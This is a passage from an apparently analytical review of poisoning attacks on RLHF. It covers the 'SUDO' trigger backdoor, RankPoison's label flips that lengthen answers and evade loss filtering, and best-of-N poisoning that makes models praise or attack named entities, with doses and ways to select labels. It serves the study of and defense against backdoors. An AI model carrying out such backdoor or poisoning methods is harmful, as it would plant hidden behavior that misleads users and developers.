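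Another variant added the helpfulness half of the Anthropic data to the reward model's training and to PPO. Rando and Tramèr suspected that training only for harmlessness might teach the policy to dodge every question, which would leave no harmful answers to reinforce. Adding this data did not make the attack work.

The successes at 3% may partly explain why later authors disagree about the threshold. Pathmanathan and colleagues put it at "at least 4%" in their abstract, 3–4% in their introduction and 4–5% in their results. Rando and Tramèr give at least 5% for the general backdoor and about 3% only for a narrow one. The choice affects comparisons between PPO and other methods, since 3% is six times a 0.5% dose for DPO and 5% is ten times that dose.

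### Why PPO needed more poison than the reward model

Rando and Tramèr hypothesize that RLHF resists poisoning because it already tolerates noisy labels. Annotators often disagree, and since training copes with this, it might also cope with poisoned data.

As stated, this explanation applies to reward model training rather than PPO, which uses no labels. The reward model tolerates scattered errors, but 212 poisoned pairs still reversed most of its triggered rankings. Annotator disagreement could still matter indirectly by keeping score gaps small. In the earlier example, where annotators agree 75% of the time, even a complete reversal gives the harmful answer a lead of only 1.10, so PPO would gain little reward by favoring it. But this argument is about the size of h, and it would apply equally to clean preferences.

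Exposure, meaning the number of triggered prompts that PPO draws, has better support. The strongest evidence comes from the single-topic attack. At a 3% dose, its reward model had a triggered accuracy of 30% on the general test set, so it had learned to reverse rankings well beyond murder. It would also have rewarded harmful answers to triggered questions about theft or drugs. But in PPO the trigger appeared only in conversations about murder, and the policy's backdoor stayed largely within that topic. The poisoned examples in the supervised fine-tuning data were also about murder, so that stage may have helped to keep the backdoor narrow.

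There are also signs that too few harmful answers turned up during training. The refusals at 4% were nearly identical, as one would expect if the policy had stopped producing anything else, although greedy decoding exaggerates the uniformity. In their 2023 experiments, Razin and colleagues found that a little supervised fine-tuning effectively remedies vanishing gradients. On some datasets, fine-tuning on 1% of the inputs let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them. By the same logic, a few poisoned examples in that stage could lead the policy to produce enough harmful answers for PPO to reinforce. Sanderson and colleagues' results fit this account, since poisoning the comparisons alone failed in their PPO runs even at 5%. The helpfulness variant also failed, which counts against this account, at least if helpfulness training did make the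 policy less evasive.

Pairwise accuracy does not measure the size of the score gaps, which is harder to judge. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that a policy can learn very slowly even from a reward model that ranks every answer correctly. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance in the scores of the policy's own answers. They also proved that one policy can learn quickly from a reward model while another learns slowly from the same one. Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the theory. A triggered accuracy of 42% at a 0.5% dose is therefore weak evidence about whether PPO will learn the backdoor.

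Rando and Tramèr recognize that a higher poisoning rate both makes the reward model more confident and puts more triggered prompts into PPO. Their main runs always changed both. To separate the two effects, one could keep a single reward model, say the one trained at 0.5%, and vary only the share of PPO prompts that contain "SUDO". If the backdoor then appeared when 5% of prompts contained the trigger, the limiting factor would be the share of triggered prompts in PPO, and an attacker who could add prompts to that stage would need only 212 false labels.

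### Conditions behind the 5% figure

The most important condition is that PPO reuses the prompts from the preference data. Anthropic's researchers described this procedure for the dataset, but InstructGPT, for example, used a separate set of prompts for PPO. With separate prompts, "SUDO" would never appear during reinforcement learning unless the attacker could plant it there too. The reward model would still be poisoned, but we could not infer anything about the policy from the 5% figure.

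Rando and Tramèr also assume that nobody checks the labels. They point out that searching for harmful text would not expose the attack, because a dataset for safety training should contain harmful prompts. Searching for strange words might expose it.

The poisoned comparisons also used answers that the attacked models had not written. An attacker who labeled fresh answers from the attacked model could look for prompts it already tends to comply with, and would know that the model might write the answers being promoted. Rando and Tramèr say only that the dynamics might differ in this case, but both advantages would ease the shortage of harmful samples, so such an attacker might need less than 5% poisoned data.

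Without the last condition, poisoned examples in the supervised fine-tuning data, the attack could require poisoning more than 5% of the preference data. Rando and Tramèr do not report the percentage needed in that case.

### A PPO backdoor at 1%

Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *GREAT* a PPO backdoor at a much lower poisoning rate. They mainly studied natural triggers, trying to make a model answer violent requests whenever the user sounded angry, and used "SUDO" for comparison. They worked mostly with DPO, but also ran PPO on two small models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, with 1% and 10% of the comparisons poisoned. GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer was harmful.

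The policies poisoned with "SUDO" gave these shares of harmful answers:

| Policy | Dose | Violent request with "SUDO" | Violent request with an angry sentence | Normal inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 1% | 62.5% | 42.0% | 22.7% |
| Gemma-2B | 10% | 70.1% | 46.3% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1% | 62.3% | 43.7% | 24.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10% | 70.3% | 49.4% | 24.8% |

Much of the 62% success rate at a 1% dose may not come from the backdoor, which would weaken the apparent contradiction of the 5% threshold. The same policies gave harmful answers to 42–44% of violent requests that came with an angry sentence instead of "SUDO", although their training had never linked anger to harmful answers. If they comply with violent requests about that often without the trigger, the trigger adds about 20 points at 1% and 21 to 24 points at 10%. The estimate is rough because the anger might itself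 change how a policy responds.

A second comparison avoids that problem. Dutta and colleagues trained policies with 100 different angry sentences as triggers at the 1% dose, then tested them on unseen angry sentences. These policies gave harmful answers 57% and 66% of the time, which is 15 and 22 percentage points more often than the policies poisoned with "SUDO" did on the same kind of input. So a 1% dose appears to produce a backdoor under PPO, though a weaker one than the raw success rates suggest.

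Several differences could explain why it worked. Dutta and colleagues poisoned and tested only violent prompts, which resembles the murder attack that succeeded at 3%. They also put poisoned data into supervised fine-tuning. They tuned their training settings on the "SUDO" attack, which may have favored it. Their policies were also far from safe to begin with. At a harm rate of about 40%, they produced plenty of harmful answers for PPO to reinforce, while policies that refuse almost everything produce very few. Finally, a success rate can show a 20-point change that might not alter a policy's single most probable answer. Measured this way, some of Rando and Tramèr's policies below 5% might also have shown a partial backdoor.

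## When PPO learns to write longer answers

Wang and colleagues got PPO-trained policies to write longer answers by flipping 3% of the comparisons, less than the 5% used for the general "SUDO" backdoor. They didn't change the supervised fine-tuning data. They chose length because providers of commercial models usually charge by the token, so longer answers are more expensive. Length is also separate from safety, so they could test whether an attacker can add a new goal while the safety training still appears to work.

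They started from LLaMA-7B and fine-tuned it on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with example answers. The comparisons came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of about 330,000 pairs with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained the reward model on the harmlessness labels alone, then ran one epoch of PPO on prompts from the same dataset. The attacked runs differed from the clean baseline only in the flipped labels, so the attack could affect the policy only through the reward model's scores.

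### Which labels to flip

Wang and colleagues call their selection method RankPoison. They first select the pairs in which annotators preferred the shorter answer, since flipping one of these labels rewards length. From these they keep the pairs whose two answers get the closest scores from a clean reward model, up to a quarter of the whole dataset. By those scores the two answers are about equally safe, so flipping the label should do little harm to the safety training. They then flip the pairs with the largest difference in length until they have poisoned the chosen share of the dataset. To poison 5%, they flip a fifth of this pool, or about 16,500 pairs.

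For comparison, they also flipped labels at random within the same first group, so these flips reward length too, but they were chosen without regard to safety or the size of the length difference. The paper describes them as 5% of the attack candidates. If that is literally correct, they make up less than 5% of the dataset, and part of RankPoison's advantage would come from flipping more labels.

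The safety filter reduces RankPoison's effect on answer length by more than half. When 5% of the preference data is poisoned, the attack adds 23 tokens to the average answer with the filter and 53 without it. But the share of harmful answers is also higher without the filter, at 16.7% compared with 9.9%.

The filter needs a clean reward model, which an attacker may not have. Wang and colleagues therefore tried replacing it with BeaverDam-7B, a published classifier that detects harmful answers. The attack worked slightly better, with answers averaging 90.8 tokens and a harmfulness of 8.3%. The harmfulness figure is probably too low, because they used the same classifier to evaluate the finished policy.

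### Results at a 5% dose

| | Clean labels | Random flips | RankPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length, in tokens | 63.10 | 73.51 | 85.63 |
| Answers longer than the baseline's | – | 57.09% | 73.10% |
| Harmful answers | 7.41% | 13.65% | 9.90% |
| Average score from a clean reward model | 2.54 | 2.26 | 2.69 |
| Test pairs where the trained reward model scores the longer answer higher | 41.52% | 46.06% | 50.17% |
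| Test pairs where it scores the safer answer higher | 69.92% | 69.86% | 68.95% |

RankPoison makes answers 36% longer on average, and random label flips make them 16% longer. Much of the added text is padding. When asked how to make a bomb at home, the baseline model refuses in 46 tokens. The poisoned model also refuses, but takes 127 tokens, listing several related illegal acts and repeating that the attempt is not worth it.

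A developer could easily miss this attack. The harmfulness rate rises by 2.5 points, but the clean reward model scores the poisoned policy's answers slightly higher than the baseline's. GPT-4 compared the two policies' answers for helpfulness and rated 71% of the comparisons a tie, preferring the poisoned policy in 18% and the baseline in 12%. Longer answers might not look suspicious either, because clean preference training often produces them. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B policies with PPO on three helpfulness datasets, and average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on one, 203 to 257 on another and 59 to 94 on the third. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes the same tendency in RLHF and DPO.

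Singhal and colleagues found that PPO did not lengthen answers when the reward model was trained only on Anthropic's harmlessness data. This reward model's scores fell slightly as answers got longer, with a correlation of about −0.3. The researchers suggest that short answers, such as refusals, are often the harmless ones. The clean reward model in the table fits this pattern, since it scores the longer answer higher in only 41.5% of pairs.

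RankPoison raised that figure to 50.2%, so the poisoned reward model had no overall preference for longer answers on the test pairs. Yet the policy learned to write answers a third longer. Removing RankPoison's safety filter raised the reward model's figure by only 1.5 points but more than doubled the added length. In the "SUDO" experiment, by contrast, a 5% dose reversed nearly all of the reward model's triggered rankings, and that was only just enough to change the policy.

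A likely reason is that the reward model compares different kinds of answers in the test pairs than during PPO. In a test pair, one answer is often clearly more harmful, so a mild preference for length rarely changes which one scores higher. During PPO, the policy may respond to a prompt only with safe refusals. If those refusals differ mainly in length, even a mild preference for length determines which of them PPO reinforces.

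Wang and colleagues also tested a simple defense, which removes the 5% of training pairs with the highest loss and retrains. Average length fell from 85.6 to 76.8 tokens, so about 60% of the increase remained. RankPoison is well suited to evade this filter because it flips pairs with nearly equal scores. Under a clean reward model, a flipped pair with no score gap has a loss of only 0.69. An unpoisoned label that contradicts the model by a gap of 2 has a loss of 2.13, so the filter would remove it first. Harmfulness rose from 9.9% to 12.0% after filtering, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the defense damages safety. But they report no run with the filter on clean data, so the rise could also have come from the remaining poison or from chance.

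### Other models, data and targets

The next table gives the average length in tokens for each variant of the experiment. The first row repeats the main result, which used greedy decoding.

| Setting | Clean labels | Random flips | RankPoison | RankPoison answers longer than the baseline's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 63.10 | 73.51 | 85.63 | 73.10% |
| LLaMA-7B, sampled answers | 72.88 | 83.48 | 97.30 | 70.87% |
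| LLaMA-13B | 68.28 | 76.26 | 84.53 | 73.69% |
| OPT-6.7B | 54.58 | 56.56 | 60.89 | 50.20% |
| Anthropic harmlessness data | 42.34 | 42.49 | 55.12 | 69.11% |

The effect is about the same when answers are sampled instead of decoded greedily. The 13B model's answers grow 24% longer, somewhat less than the 7B model's, and its harmfulness rises by less than a point. OPT-6.7B, a model from another family, gains only 12% in length. Wang and colleagues consider it a poor base for this kind of training, because 41% of its answers were harmful even after PPO with a clean reward model. Poisoning also barely changed its reward model, which scored the longer answer higher in 40.2% of pairs instead of 39.0%.

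The last row uses the hh-rlhf dataset, whose harmlessness half was also the basis of the "SUDO" attack. RankPoison lengthened answers by 30%, while random flips added only 0.15 tokens. The random flips did raise the policy's harmfulness, from 20.8% to 27.8%.

Choosing the pairs carefully therefore matters much more here than it did for "SUDO", where random pairs worked about as well as selected ones. The trigger probably explains the difference. Every "SUDO" pair contains the same word, so the reward model learns the same association from each one. Without a trigger, it learns about length from a flipped pair only if the answers differ in length, and it learns this most clearly when they differ a lot in length but are otherwise similar.

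With random flips on hh-rlhf, average length was practically unchanged, yet the last column shows that 42.7% of the answers were longer than the baseline's. This figure can be below 50% for a policy with no change in length because ties count against the attack, which is why the baseline scores 0% against itself. Wang and colleagues' 50% threshold for success is therefore stricter than it appears. On OPT-6.7B, RankPoison barely passes it with answers that are 12% longer on average.

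Wang and colleagues also used RankPoison to flip 5% of the labels in favor of answers with more exclamation marks. The frequency of exclamation marks in the policy's answers rose from 1.70% to 76.31%, a much larger change than any they obtained in length.

### The dose curve

Wang and colleagues plot their results for the five doses they tested on LLaMA-7B, and print exact values only for 5%.

| Dose | Share of the filtered pool flipped | Answers longer than the baseline's, with RankPoison |
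|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | Below 50% |
| 3% | 12% | Above 50% |
| 5% | 20% | 73.1% |
| 10% | 40% | Lower than at 5% |
| 20% | 80% | Lower than at 5% |

Random flips also fail at 1%. From 3% upward, RankPoison produces longer answers than random flips do, and it is less harmful at every dose. Wang and colleagues take the failure at 1% as a sign that RLHF is robust to small amounts of poison. But the criterion is strict, so answers could have become slightly longer even when the result is below 50%.

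The decline above 5% results from how they choose the pairs. The filtered pool always contains a quarter of the dataset. At 5%, they can flip the fifth of the pool with the largest length differences, but at 20% they have to flip four fifths of it, including many pairs whose answers are similar in length. The additional flips teach the reward model less about length while still adding false safety labels. An attacker who relaxed the filter as the dose grew would not run out of pairs with large length differences so quickly. The decline therefore doesn't show that adding more poison generally weakens an attack. *PoisonBench* (2024), a benchmark that tested 21 models in eight scenarios, found a log-linear relationship between the poisoning rate and attack strength.

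But the shrinking supply of good pairs does not fully explain the decline. The pairs flipped at 10% include all those flipped at 5%, and the extra ones also favor the longer answer, so one would expect the curve to flatten rather than fall. Perhaps the extra pairs weaken the reward model's preference for long answers, because it now has to fit many flipped labels that length hardly explains. The fall could also be partly chance, since the paper reports no repeat runs.

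Training the policy longer strengthens the attack without more poison. Wang and colleagues ran PPO for one, two or three epochs with the same poisoned reward model. With more epochs, the answers got longer and fewer of them were harmful. A second epoch also made the "SUDO" attack work at 3%. For both attacks, then, a threshold measured after one epoch may be too high for a developer who trains longer.

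Training the reward model for longer had a less steady effect. With PPO fixed at one epoch, answers were longest after two epochs of reward model training and shortest after one. Yet the reward model trained for one epoch scored the longer answer higher more often than the other two did, so test accuracy on length would have been misleading about which of the three was most dangerous.

### "How" as a trigger

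In the triggered version of the attack, Wang and colleagues again flipped 5% of the dataset, but only pairs whose prompt contained "How". Fewer than a quarter of the pairs contain the word, so they narrowed the filtered pool from 25% to 10% of the dataset. The attack therefore flipped half of the pool, which left less room to select pairs with large length differences. It also flipped more than a fifth of all "How" pairs.

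| | "How" questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length, clean labels | 65.27 | 62.26 |
| Mean length, random flips | 67.08 | 61.29 |
| Mean length, RankPoison | 80.82 | 71.09 |
| Reward model scores the longer answer higher, clean labels | 32.89% | 43.55% |
| Same, random flips | 58.63% | 44.04% |
| Same, RankPoison | 64.82% | 44.32% |

With RankPoison, 70% of the answers to "How" questions are longer than the baseline's, compared with 54% for other questions. The reward model's preference for longer answers roughly doubled on "How" prompts and stayed almost the same elsewhere. The policy, however, added 15.6 tokens to answers to "How" questions and 8.8 to the rest. The added length on other questions must therefore have arisen during PPO.

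Such spreading seems plausible, because one set of parameters produces all of the policy's answers. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes a game in which an agent can keep using a key or switch to a hammer. In one training run, the agent never tried the hammer under one of the game's rules, yet its probability of switching under that rule rose by 93 percentage points. This spreading is a disadvantage for an attacker who wants to stay hidden. The "SUDO" attack did not spread to ordinary prompts, perhaps because the reward model penalized harmful answers there, whereas nothing comparable kept the answers to other questions short.

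Random flips had little effect on answer length in this version. The reward model's preference for longer answers to "How" prompts rose by 26 points, but the policy's answers grew by fewer than two tokens.

The safety results suggest considerable variation between runs. Under RankPoison, the rate of harmful answers to questions without "How" rose from 8.5% to 14.3%, although the attack had flipped none of the labels for these questions and the reward model's safety accuracy on them was unchanged. Either this damage also spread during PPO, or harmfulness can differ by several points between runs. In the second case, the difference between 7.4% and 9.9% in the main experiment could also be due to chance.

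### Why length may be easy to change

Wang and colleagues do not compare their attack with one on harmful behavior, so the following explanation is an inference. A policy that refuses nearly every harmful request seldom produces a harmful answer for PPO to reinforce, but its refusals vary in length. If the reward model favors longer answers even slightly, PPO can learn about length from almost every sample.

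Part of the theoretical basis comes from Razin and colleagues, who found that PPO learns little from a prompt whose answers all score about the same. Variation in length creates variation in reward, which removes this obstacle. Their result only sets an upper limit on the gradient, so it does not guarantee that the policy will learn quickly.

The exact solution of the PPO objective gives a sense of the amounts involved. Suppose each extra token adds k to an answer's reward, and the starting policy's answers to a prompt have roughly normally distributed lengths with standard deviation s. The best policy then writes answers that are longer on average by

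k × s² / β

We can estimate s from data reported by Singhal and colleagues. They drew eight answers per prompt from fine-tuned LLaMA-7B models and kept the longest. On their three datasets, the longest answers averaged 141, 249 and 117 tokens, compared with 100, 203 and 59 for ordinary answers. If answer lengths are normally distributed, the longest of eight lies on average about 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so s is between 29 and 41 tokens.

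If s is 30 and β is 0.1, k must be 0.0025 to add 22.5 tokens. An answer 30 tokens longer than another therefore needs to score only 0.075 higher. By the earlier calculation, raising a harmful answer's probability from 1% to 50% requires a score lead of 0.46, about six times as much. These figures come from other prompts and an assumed β, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't predict Wang and colleagues' result.

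Reward models also learn to prefer longer answers easily. In the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues used, the labels favor the longer answer in only 56%, 60% and 63% of pairs. But when the reward models scored several answers to the same prompt, their scores had correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 with length. Flipping 5% of a dataset's labels toward longer answers raises the share favoring the longer answer by five percentage points, which is almost the six-point gap between the first of these datasets and an even split.

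The length attack also benefits from applying to every prompt. By contrast, "SUDO" appears in only 500 of every 10,000 PPO prompts at a 5% dose, and a policy that complies 1% of the time would give about five harmful answers to them. The exclamation-mark attack applies to every prompt too. If 1.7% of the starting policy's answers contained an exclamation mark, as in the clean baseline, 10,000 prompts would yield 170 examples to reinforce. So a habit doesn't have to be common at the start, provided that it can appear in the answer to any prompt.

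Evidence from other kinds of reinforcement learning partly supports the idea. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* reports that in the key-and-hammer game, training strengthened the agent's existing habit when switching was rare in the data it had learned from. But when 1 in 23 decisions in the data was a switch, 9 of 10 runs in one setting learned to switch. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could allow a more direct test.

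However, a rare behavior can still take over if its reward is high enough. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Zhang (2026) used poisoned supervised fine-tuning to teach models to consult an outside tool that the attacker controlled, but afterward they did so at most 0.2% of the time. Reinforcement learning with unaltered data and rewards then raised the rate to between 40% and 98% on inputs like those in training. The tool always gave correct answers, so using it earned more reward than the models' own attempts. The size of the reward gap may therefore matter as much for "SUDO" as the shortage of harmful answers.

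## Best-of-N selection and repeated retraining

Under PPO, the poisoned reward model has to score the attacker's answer well above the alternatives. Under best-of-N, it only has to score that answer highest, because the top-scoring answer becomes training data whether the margin is 0.01 or 10. Baumgärtner and colleagues ran best-of-N selection and retraining three times in a row with the same poisoned reward model. After each round, they measured how often the policy promoted or attacked a chosen name.

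### Twenty-four attacks

The experiments covered six targets: Antifa, Coca Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Shell. Each target had one attack to make the policy speak well of it and a separate one to make the policy speak badly of it. Running these on two datasets gave 24 attacks. The reward model was FLAN-T5 XL, with 3 billion parameters, and the policy was FLAN-T5 XXL, with 11 billion. Both belong to a family of open language models from Google.

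In each round, the policy generated 32 answers to each prompt. Fine-tuning on the selected answers is plain imitation, with no KL penalty to keep the policy close to its starting point.

The same poisoned answers went into both the preference pairs and the SFT data, at different doses:

| | Stanford Human Preferences | Anthropic helpfulness data |
|---|---|---|
| Original preference pairs | 348,718 | 43,835 |
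| Poisoned pairs added | 3,500 (1.0%) | 2,000 (4.6%) |
| Original SFT prompts | 38,984 | 43,835 |
| Poisoned SFT answers added | 2,000 (5.1%) | 1,000 (2.3%) |

The Stanford runs have the lower dose in the pairs and the higher dose in the SFT data, so comparing results between the two datasets can't isolate the effect of either dose.

Half of the poisoned pairs in the Anthropic runs and 43% in the Stanford runs teach tone. For example, in an attack meant to make the model praise Shell, either praise of Shell or an ordinary rejected answer is ranked above criticism of Shell in these pairs.

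### Results over three rounds

The table shows ten of the 24 attacks. The third column gives the share of test pairs in which the poisoned reward model scored a poisoned answer higher than the original preferred answer. The other columns give the share of test prompts for which the policy's answer named the target in the desired tone.

| Dataset | Target and tone | Reward model prefers poisoned answer | After SFT | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
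|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Antifa, positive | 94.0% | 9.2% | 53.1% | 97.2% | 100% |
| Anthropic | Refugees, positive | 95.4% | 3.1% | 20.2% | 78.6% | 99.7% |
| Anthropic | Antifa, negative | 82.8% | 1.9% | 8.5% | 26.6% | 55.7% |
| Anthropic | Coca Cola, negative | 71.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 11.2% |
| Anthropic | Pfizer, negative | 77.1% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Stanford | Shell, positive | 88.0% | 31.1% | 84.6% | 91.4% | 93.4% |
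| Stanford | Refugees, positive | 91.7% | 8.1% | 25.0% | 29.9% | 33.9% |
| Stanford | Coca Cola, positive | 94.0% | 3.2% | 3.8% | 5.4% | 6.1% |
| Stanford | Pfizer, negative | 91.1% | 9.7% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Stanford | Shell, negative | 91.6% | 5.3% | 6.6% | 4.0% | 3.0% |

Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the share tended to rise over the rounds and reached at least 10% after the third. By this measure, 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded. The measure is loose, since it includes the Pfizer attack, in which the share doubled in the first round and then stopped growing. If the share had to reach half of all answers, 13 attacks would count as successful.

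Praise was much easier to teach than criticism. Eleven of the 12 positive attacks succeeded, compared with seven of the 12 negative ones. All six positive attacks on the Anthropic data ended above 99%, while the strongest negative attack, against Planned Parenthood, ended at 75%. In that attack, the model named Planned Parenthood in 99.8% of its answers, but a quarter of those answers were not negative. The tone figures are less reliable than the rest because PaLM 2, the language model that classified tone, matched manual labels only 80% of the time for the negative attacks on the Anthropic data.

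The strongest attacks would be easy to notice. After three rounds, one policy praised Pfizer's vaccines when asked what size breathing tube to use for a polar bear. A real attacker would probably want to stop earlier or restrict the attack to certain topics, which this study did not try.

### What the percentages count

These percentages could describe all of the policy's answers or only those the reward model ranked first out of 32. The difference is large, because a reward model that favors the target can pick an answer containing it even when few samples do.

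Most of the evidence suggests that the reported figures are shares of top-ranked answers rather than of all samples. Baumgärtner and colleagues describe their plot of the results that way, including the SFT stage, and they call the final figures shares of "top-ranked generations". This reading also fits the numbers after SFT better. In the Stanford runs, the number of poisoned answers added to the SFT data was 5.1% of the number of original ones, yet the reported rate of praise for Shell was 31.1%. Shell should not appear six times as often in the answers of a policy that imitates its training data as it does in that data. But if the reward model always ranked such an answer first, the policy would need to write one in only 1.2% of samples to reach 31.1%. The attack on Shell used the same number of poisoned SFT answers but scored only 5.3%, which suggests that the ranking accounts for much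 of the difference. However, one passage in the paper calls the SFT figure a share of "samples", so the question isn't fully settled.

If the figures do count top-ranked answers, they overstate what users would see from a policy that gives a single, unfiltered answer. In the negative Antifa attack, the final policy learned from answers selected in the previous round. About 27% of those answers attacked Antifa, if the training prompts resembled the test prompts. The final policy's unfiltered answers would therefore probably attack Antifa at a rate closer to 27% than to the reported 55.7%.

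### How selection changes the frequency of an answer

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived an exact formula for what best-of-N does to any behavior. Let g be 1 if an answer shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't. Let U be the share of the policy's own answers to the same prompt that score no higher than this one. Selection then changes the frequency of the behavior by

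N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where Cov is the covariance over the policy's answers. The behavior becomes more common if it is overrepresented among the very highest scores, and less common if it is underrepresented there.

When ties are rare, best-of-N selection multiplies the frequency of each answer by N × U^(N−1), where U is the fraction of the policy's answers that it outscores. With 32 samples, an answer that outscores 99% of the policy's answers becomes 23 times as common among the selected ones. An answer that outscores 95% becomes 6.5 times as common, one that outscores about 89% stays equally common, and one that outscores 80% almost disappears.

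One round of selection can multiply the target behavior's frequency by at most 32, however large its lead in score, but the next round starts from the new frequency. In the ideal case described earlier, where the reward model always ranks the target behavior first, one round raises its frequency from 1% to 27%. After retraining, nearly every set of 32 answers will contain at least one example of the behavior, so a second round is enough to fill the training data with it.

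The real runs were slower. In the positive Antifa attack, 9.2% of the top-ranked answers after SFT praised Antifa. If the retrained policy praised Antifa at exactly that rate, 95% of its sets of 32 answers would contain such praise, but the reward model ranked an answer with praise first for only 53% of prompts. Either the reward model often ranked other answers higher, or the praise was concentrated on certain prompts, which would leave many sets with none.

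The formula also helps explain the failures. Baumgärtner and colleagues plotted where the reward model ranked every answer that named the target. In successful attacks, these answers clustered at the top. In two of the failures, where the target was refugees in the Anthropic data and Shell in the Stanford data, they were spread more evenly across the ranking. If the spread were perfectly even, the covariance would be zero and selection would leave the frequency unchanged in every round. Baumgärtner and colleagues suspect that the reward model didn't recognize the policy's mentions of the target because they differed from the poisoned text. The "SUDO" results also gave reason to doubt that accuracy measured on dataset text holds for text the policy writes.

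### The two cut-offs

Baumgärtner and colleagues draw two thresholds from their 24 attacks. They write that the reward model must prefer the poisoned answer to the original preferred one in at least 82.8% of test pairs, or the attack fails. They also report that the attack succeeded whenever the SFT model named the target more than 5.3% of the time. Counting the attacks on each side gives this:

| | Attacks | Successful |
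|---|---|---|
| Reward model at or above 82.8% | 20 | 17 |
| Reward model below 82.8% | 4 | 1 |
| SFT model above 5.3% | 12 | 12 |
| SFT model at or below 5.3% | 12 | 6 |

The 82.8% figure is for the reward model in the negative Antifa attack on the Anthropic data. Only one successful attack had a weaker reward model. As they note, the negative Coca Cola attack reached 11.2% with a reward model at only 71.4%. They suggest that other weakly poisoned reward models might also succeed with more rounds. A high value does not guarantee success, since three attacks failed with reward models between 87% and 94%.

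The 5.3% figure is the starting rate of the negative Shell attack on the Stanford data, the highest of any attack that failed. Every attack in these runs that started above 5.3% worked, as did half of those that started at or below it.

Both cut-offs were chosen after the results were in, and the 24 attacks are not independent, because they share base models, two datasets, six targets and the language model that wrote the poison. Even 12 successes in 12 independent attacks, with a cut-off fixed in advance, would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 22%. Two attacks show how poorly the cut-offs predict outcomes. Praise of refugees in the Anthropic runs rose from 3.1% to 99.7% with a reward model at 95.4%, while praise of Coca Cola in the Stanford runs rose only from 3.2% to 6.1% with a reward model at 94.0%.

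One reason is that the reward-model measure averages over all comparisons, while selection depends on the very top of the ranking. Suppose answers that mention the target are rare and always outscore exactly 83% of the policy's other answers. Best-of-32 selection would cut them to a tenth of their original frequency. If they instead outscored all the other answers two thirds of the time and half of them the rest of the time, the average would still be 83%, but best-of-32 selection would make them about 21 times as common.

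Baumgärtner and colleagues conclude that an attacker who can poison only the reward model would probably succeed only if the clean policy already names the target at least 5.3% of the time, as it might with a very common name. If 5.3% is a rate per sample, then 32 independent samples contain at least one mention with a probability of 1 − 0.947³², or about 82%, so the reward model would have a mention to select for most prompts. But if it is a rate among top-ranked answers, the policy may need far fewer mentions. A reward model that always ranked mentions first would put the target in 5.3% of top-ranked answers even if the policy named it in only about one in 600 samples. Real reward models miss some mentions, so the policy would need to name the target more often than that, but the required rate could still be well below 5.3%.

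### Smaller doses in the reward model

Baumgärtner and colleagues also trained reward models with less poisoned data. The table shows averages over the six targets and both tones. Its last column shows how often the reward model scores the original answer higher than one that names the target in the wrong tone, so a high value means that the model has learned to use tone in its scoring.

| Reward model | Poisoned pairs | Prefers poisoned answer to original | Prefers original to wrong tone |
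|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, clean | 0 | 22.2% | 77.8% |
| Anthropic, half dose | 1,000 (2.3%) | 86.2% | 20.6% |
| Anthropic, full dose | 2,000 (4.6%) | 87.8% | 78.7% |
| Anthropic, no tone pairs | 1,000 (2.3%) | 99.6% | 0.6% |
| Stanford, clean | 0 | 64.7% | 35.3% |
| Stanford, reduced dose | 2,000 (0.6%) | 78.7% | 61.0% |
| Stanford, full dose | 3,500 (1.0%) | 89.8% | 70.9% |
| Stanford, no tone pairs | 2,000 (0.6%) | 98.1% | 2.0% |

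Halving the dose on the Anthropic data barely weakened the preference for the target, but the reward model stopped distinguishing praise from criticism. On the Stanford data, the preference fell by 11 points, but the reduced set also had a larger proportion of tone pairs, so the dose was not the only change.

The content of the poisoned pairs can matter more than their number. With 1,000 pairs that prefer the target to a rejected answer, the Anthropic reward model chose the poisoned answer almost every time, more often than with 2,000 pairs of mixed kinds. The tone pairs also teach the model to reject some answers that name the target, which complicates what it has to learn. An attacker who wants a name to appear and doesn't care about tone could therefore get a stronger effect from half as many pairs, at least in the reward model.

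Baumgärtner and colleagues did not train policies with any of these reward models, so the lowest doses they tested with a fully trained policy are still 1.0% and 4.6% of the pairs. Results also varied more between targets at the reduced doses. On the Anthropic data, the standard deviation across attacks rose from 9.5 to 12.5 points.

The 82.8% cut-off represents very different amounts of learning on the Stanford and Anthropic data, because unpoisoned reward models start at different levels. On the Stanford data, an unpoisoned model already prefers the poisoned answers, which PaLM 2 wrote, to the most upvoted Reddit answers in 65% of pairs, so reaching the cut-off takes a rise of 18 points. On the Anthropic data, it takes a rise of 61 points.

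### Separate data for the two stages

These experiments used a single poisoned dataset for both stages. If a developer took the SFT data and the comparisons from different sources, an attacker would have to poison both.

To estimate the effect of a clean reward model, Baumgärtner and colleagues used an unpoisoned one to select among the poisoned policies' answers after each stage. After SFT and the first round, it seldom selected an answer that named the target, although such answers were available and the poisoned reward model scored them higher. It began to select them only once most of the policy's answers contained the target.

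This supports the defense, but the test is a simulation. The policies after rounds 1 to 3 had all learned from the poisoned reward model's choices, so only the SFT stage shows the responses a clean reward model would choose from if it were used from the start. The test also did not include retraining a policy on the clean model's choices. If the clean model rejects most responses that mention the target, retraining should make those responses even less common, and the later stages in which it failed to reject them would never arise.

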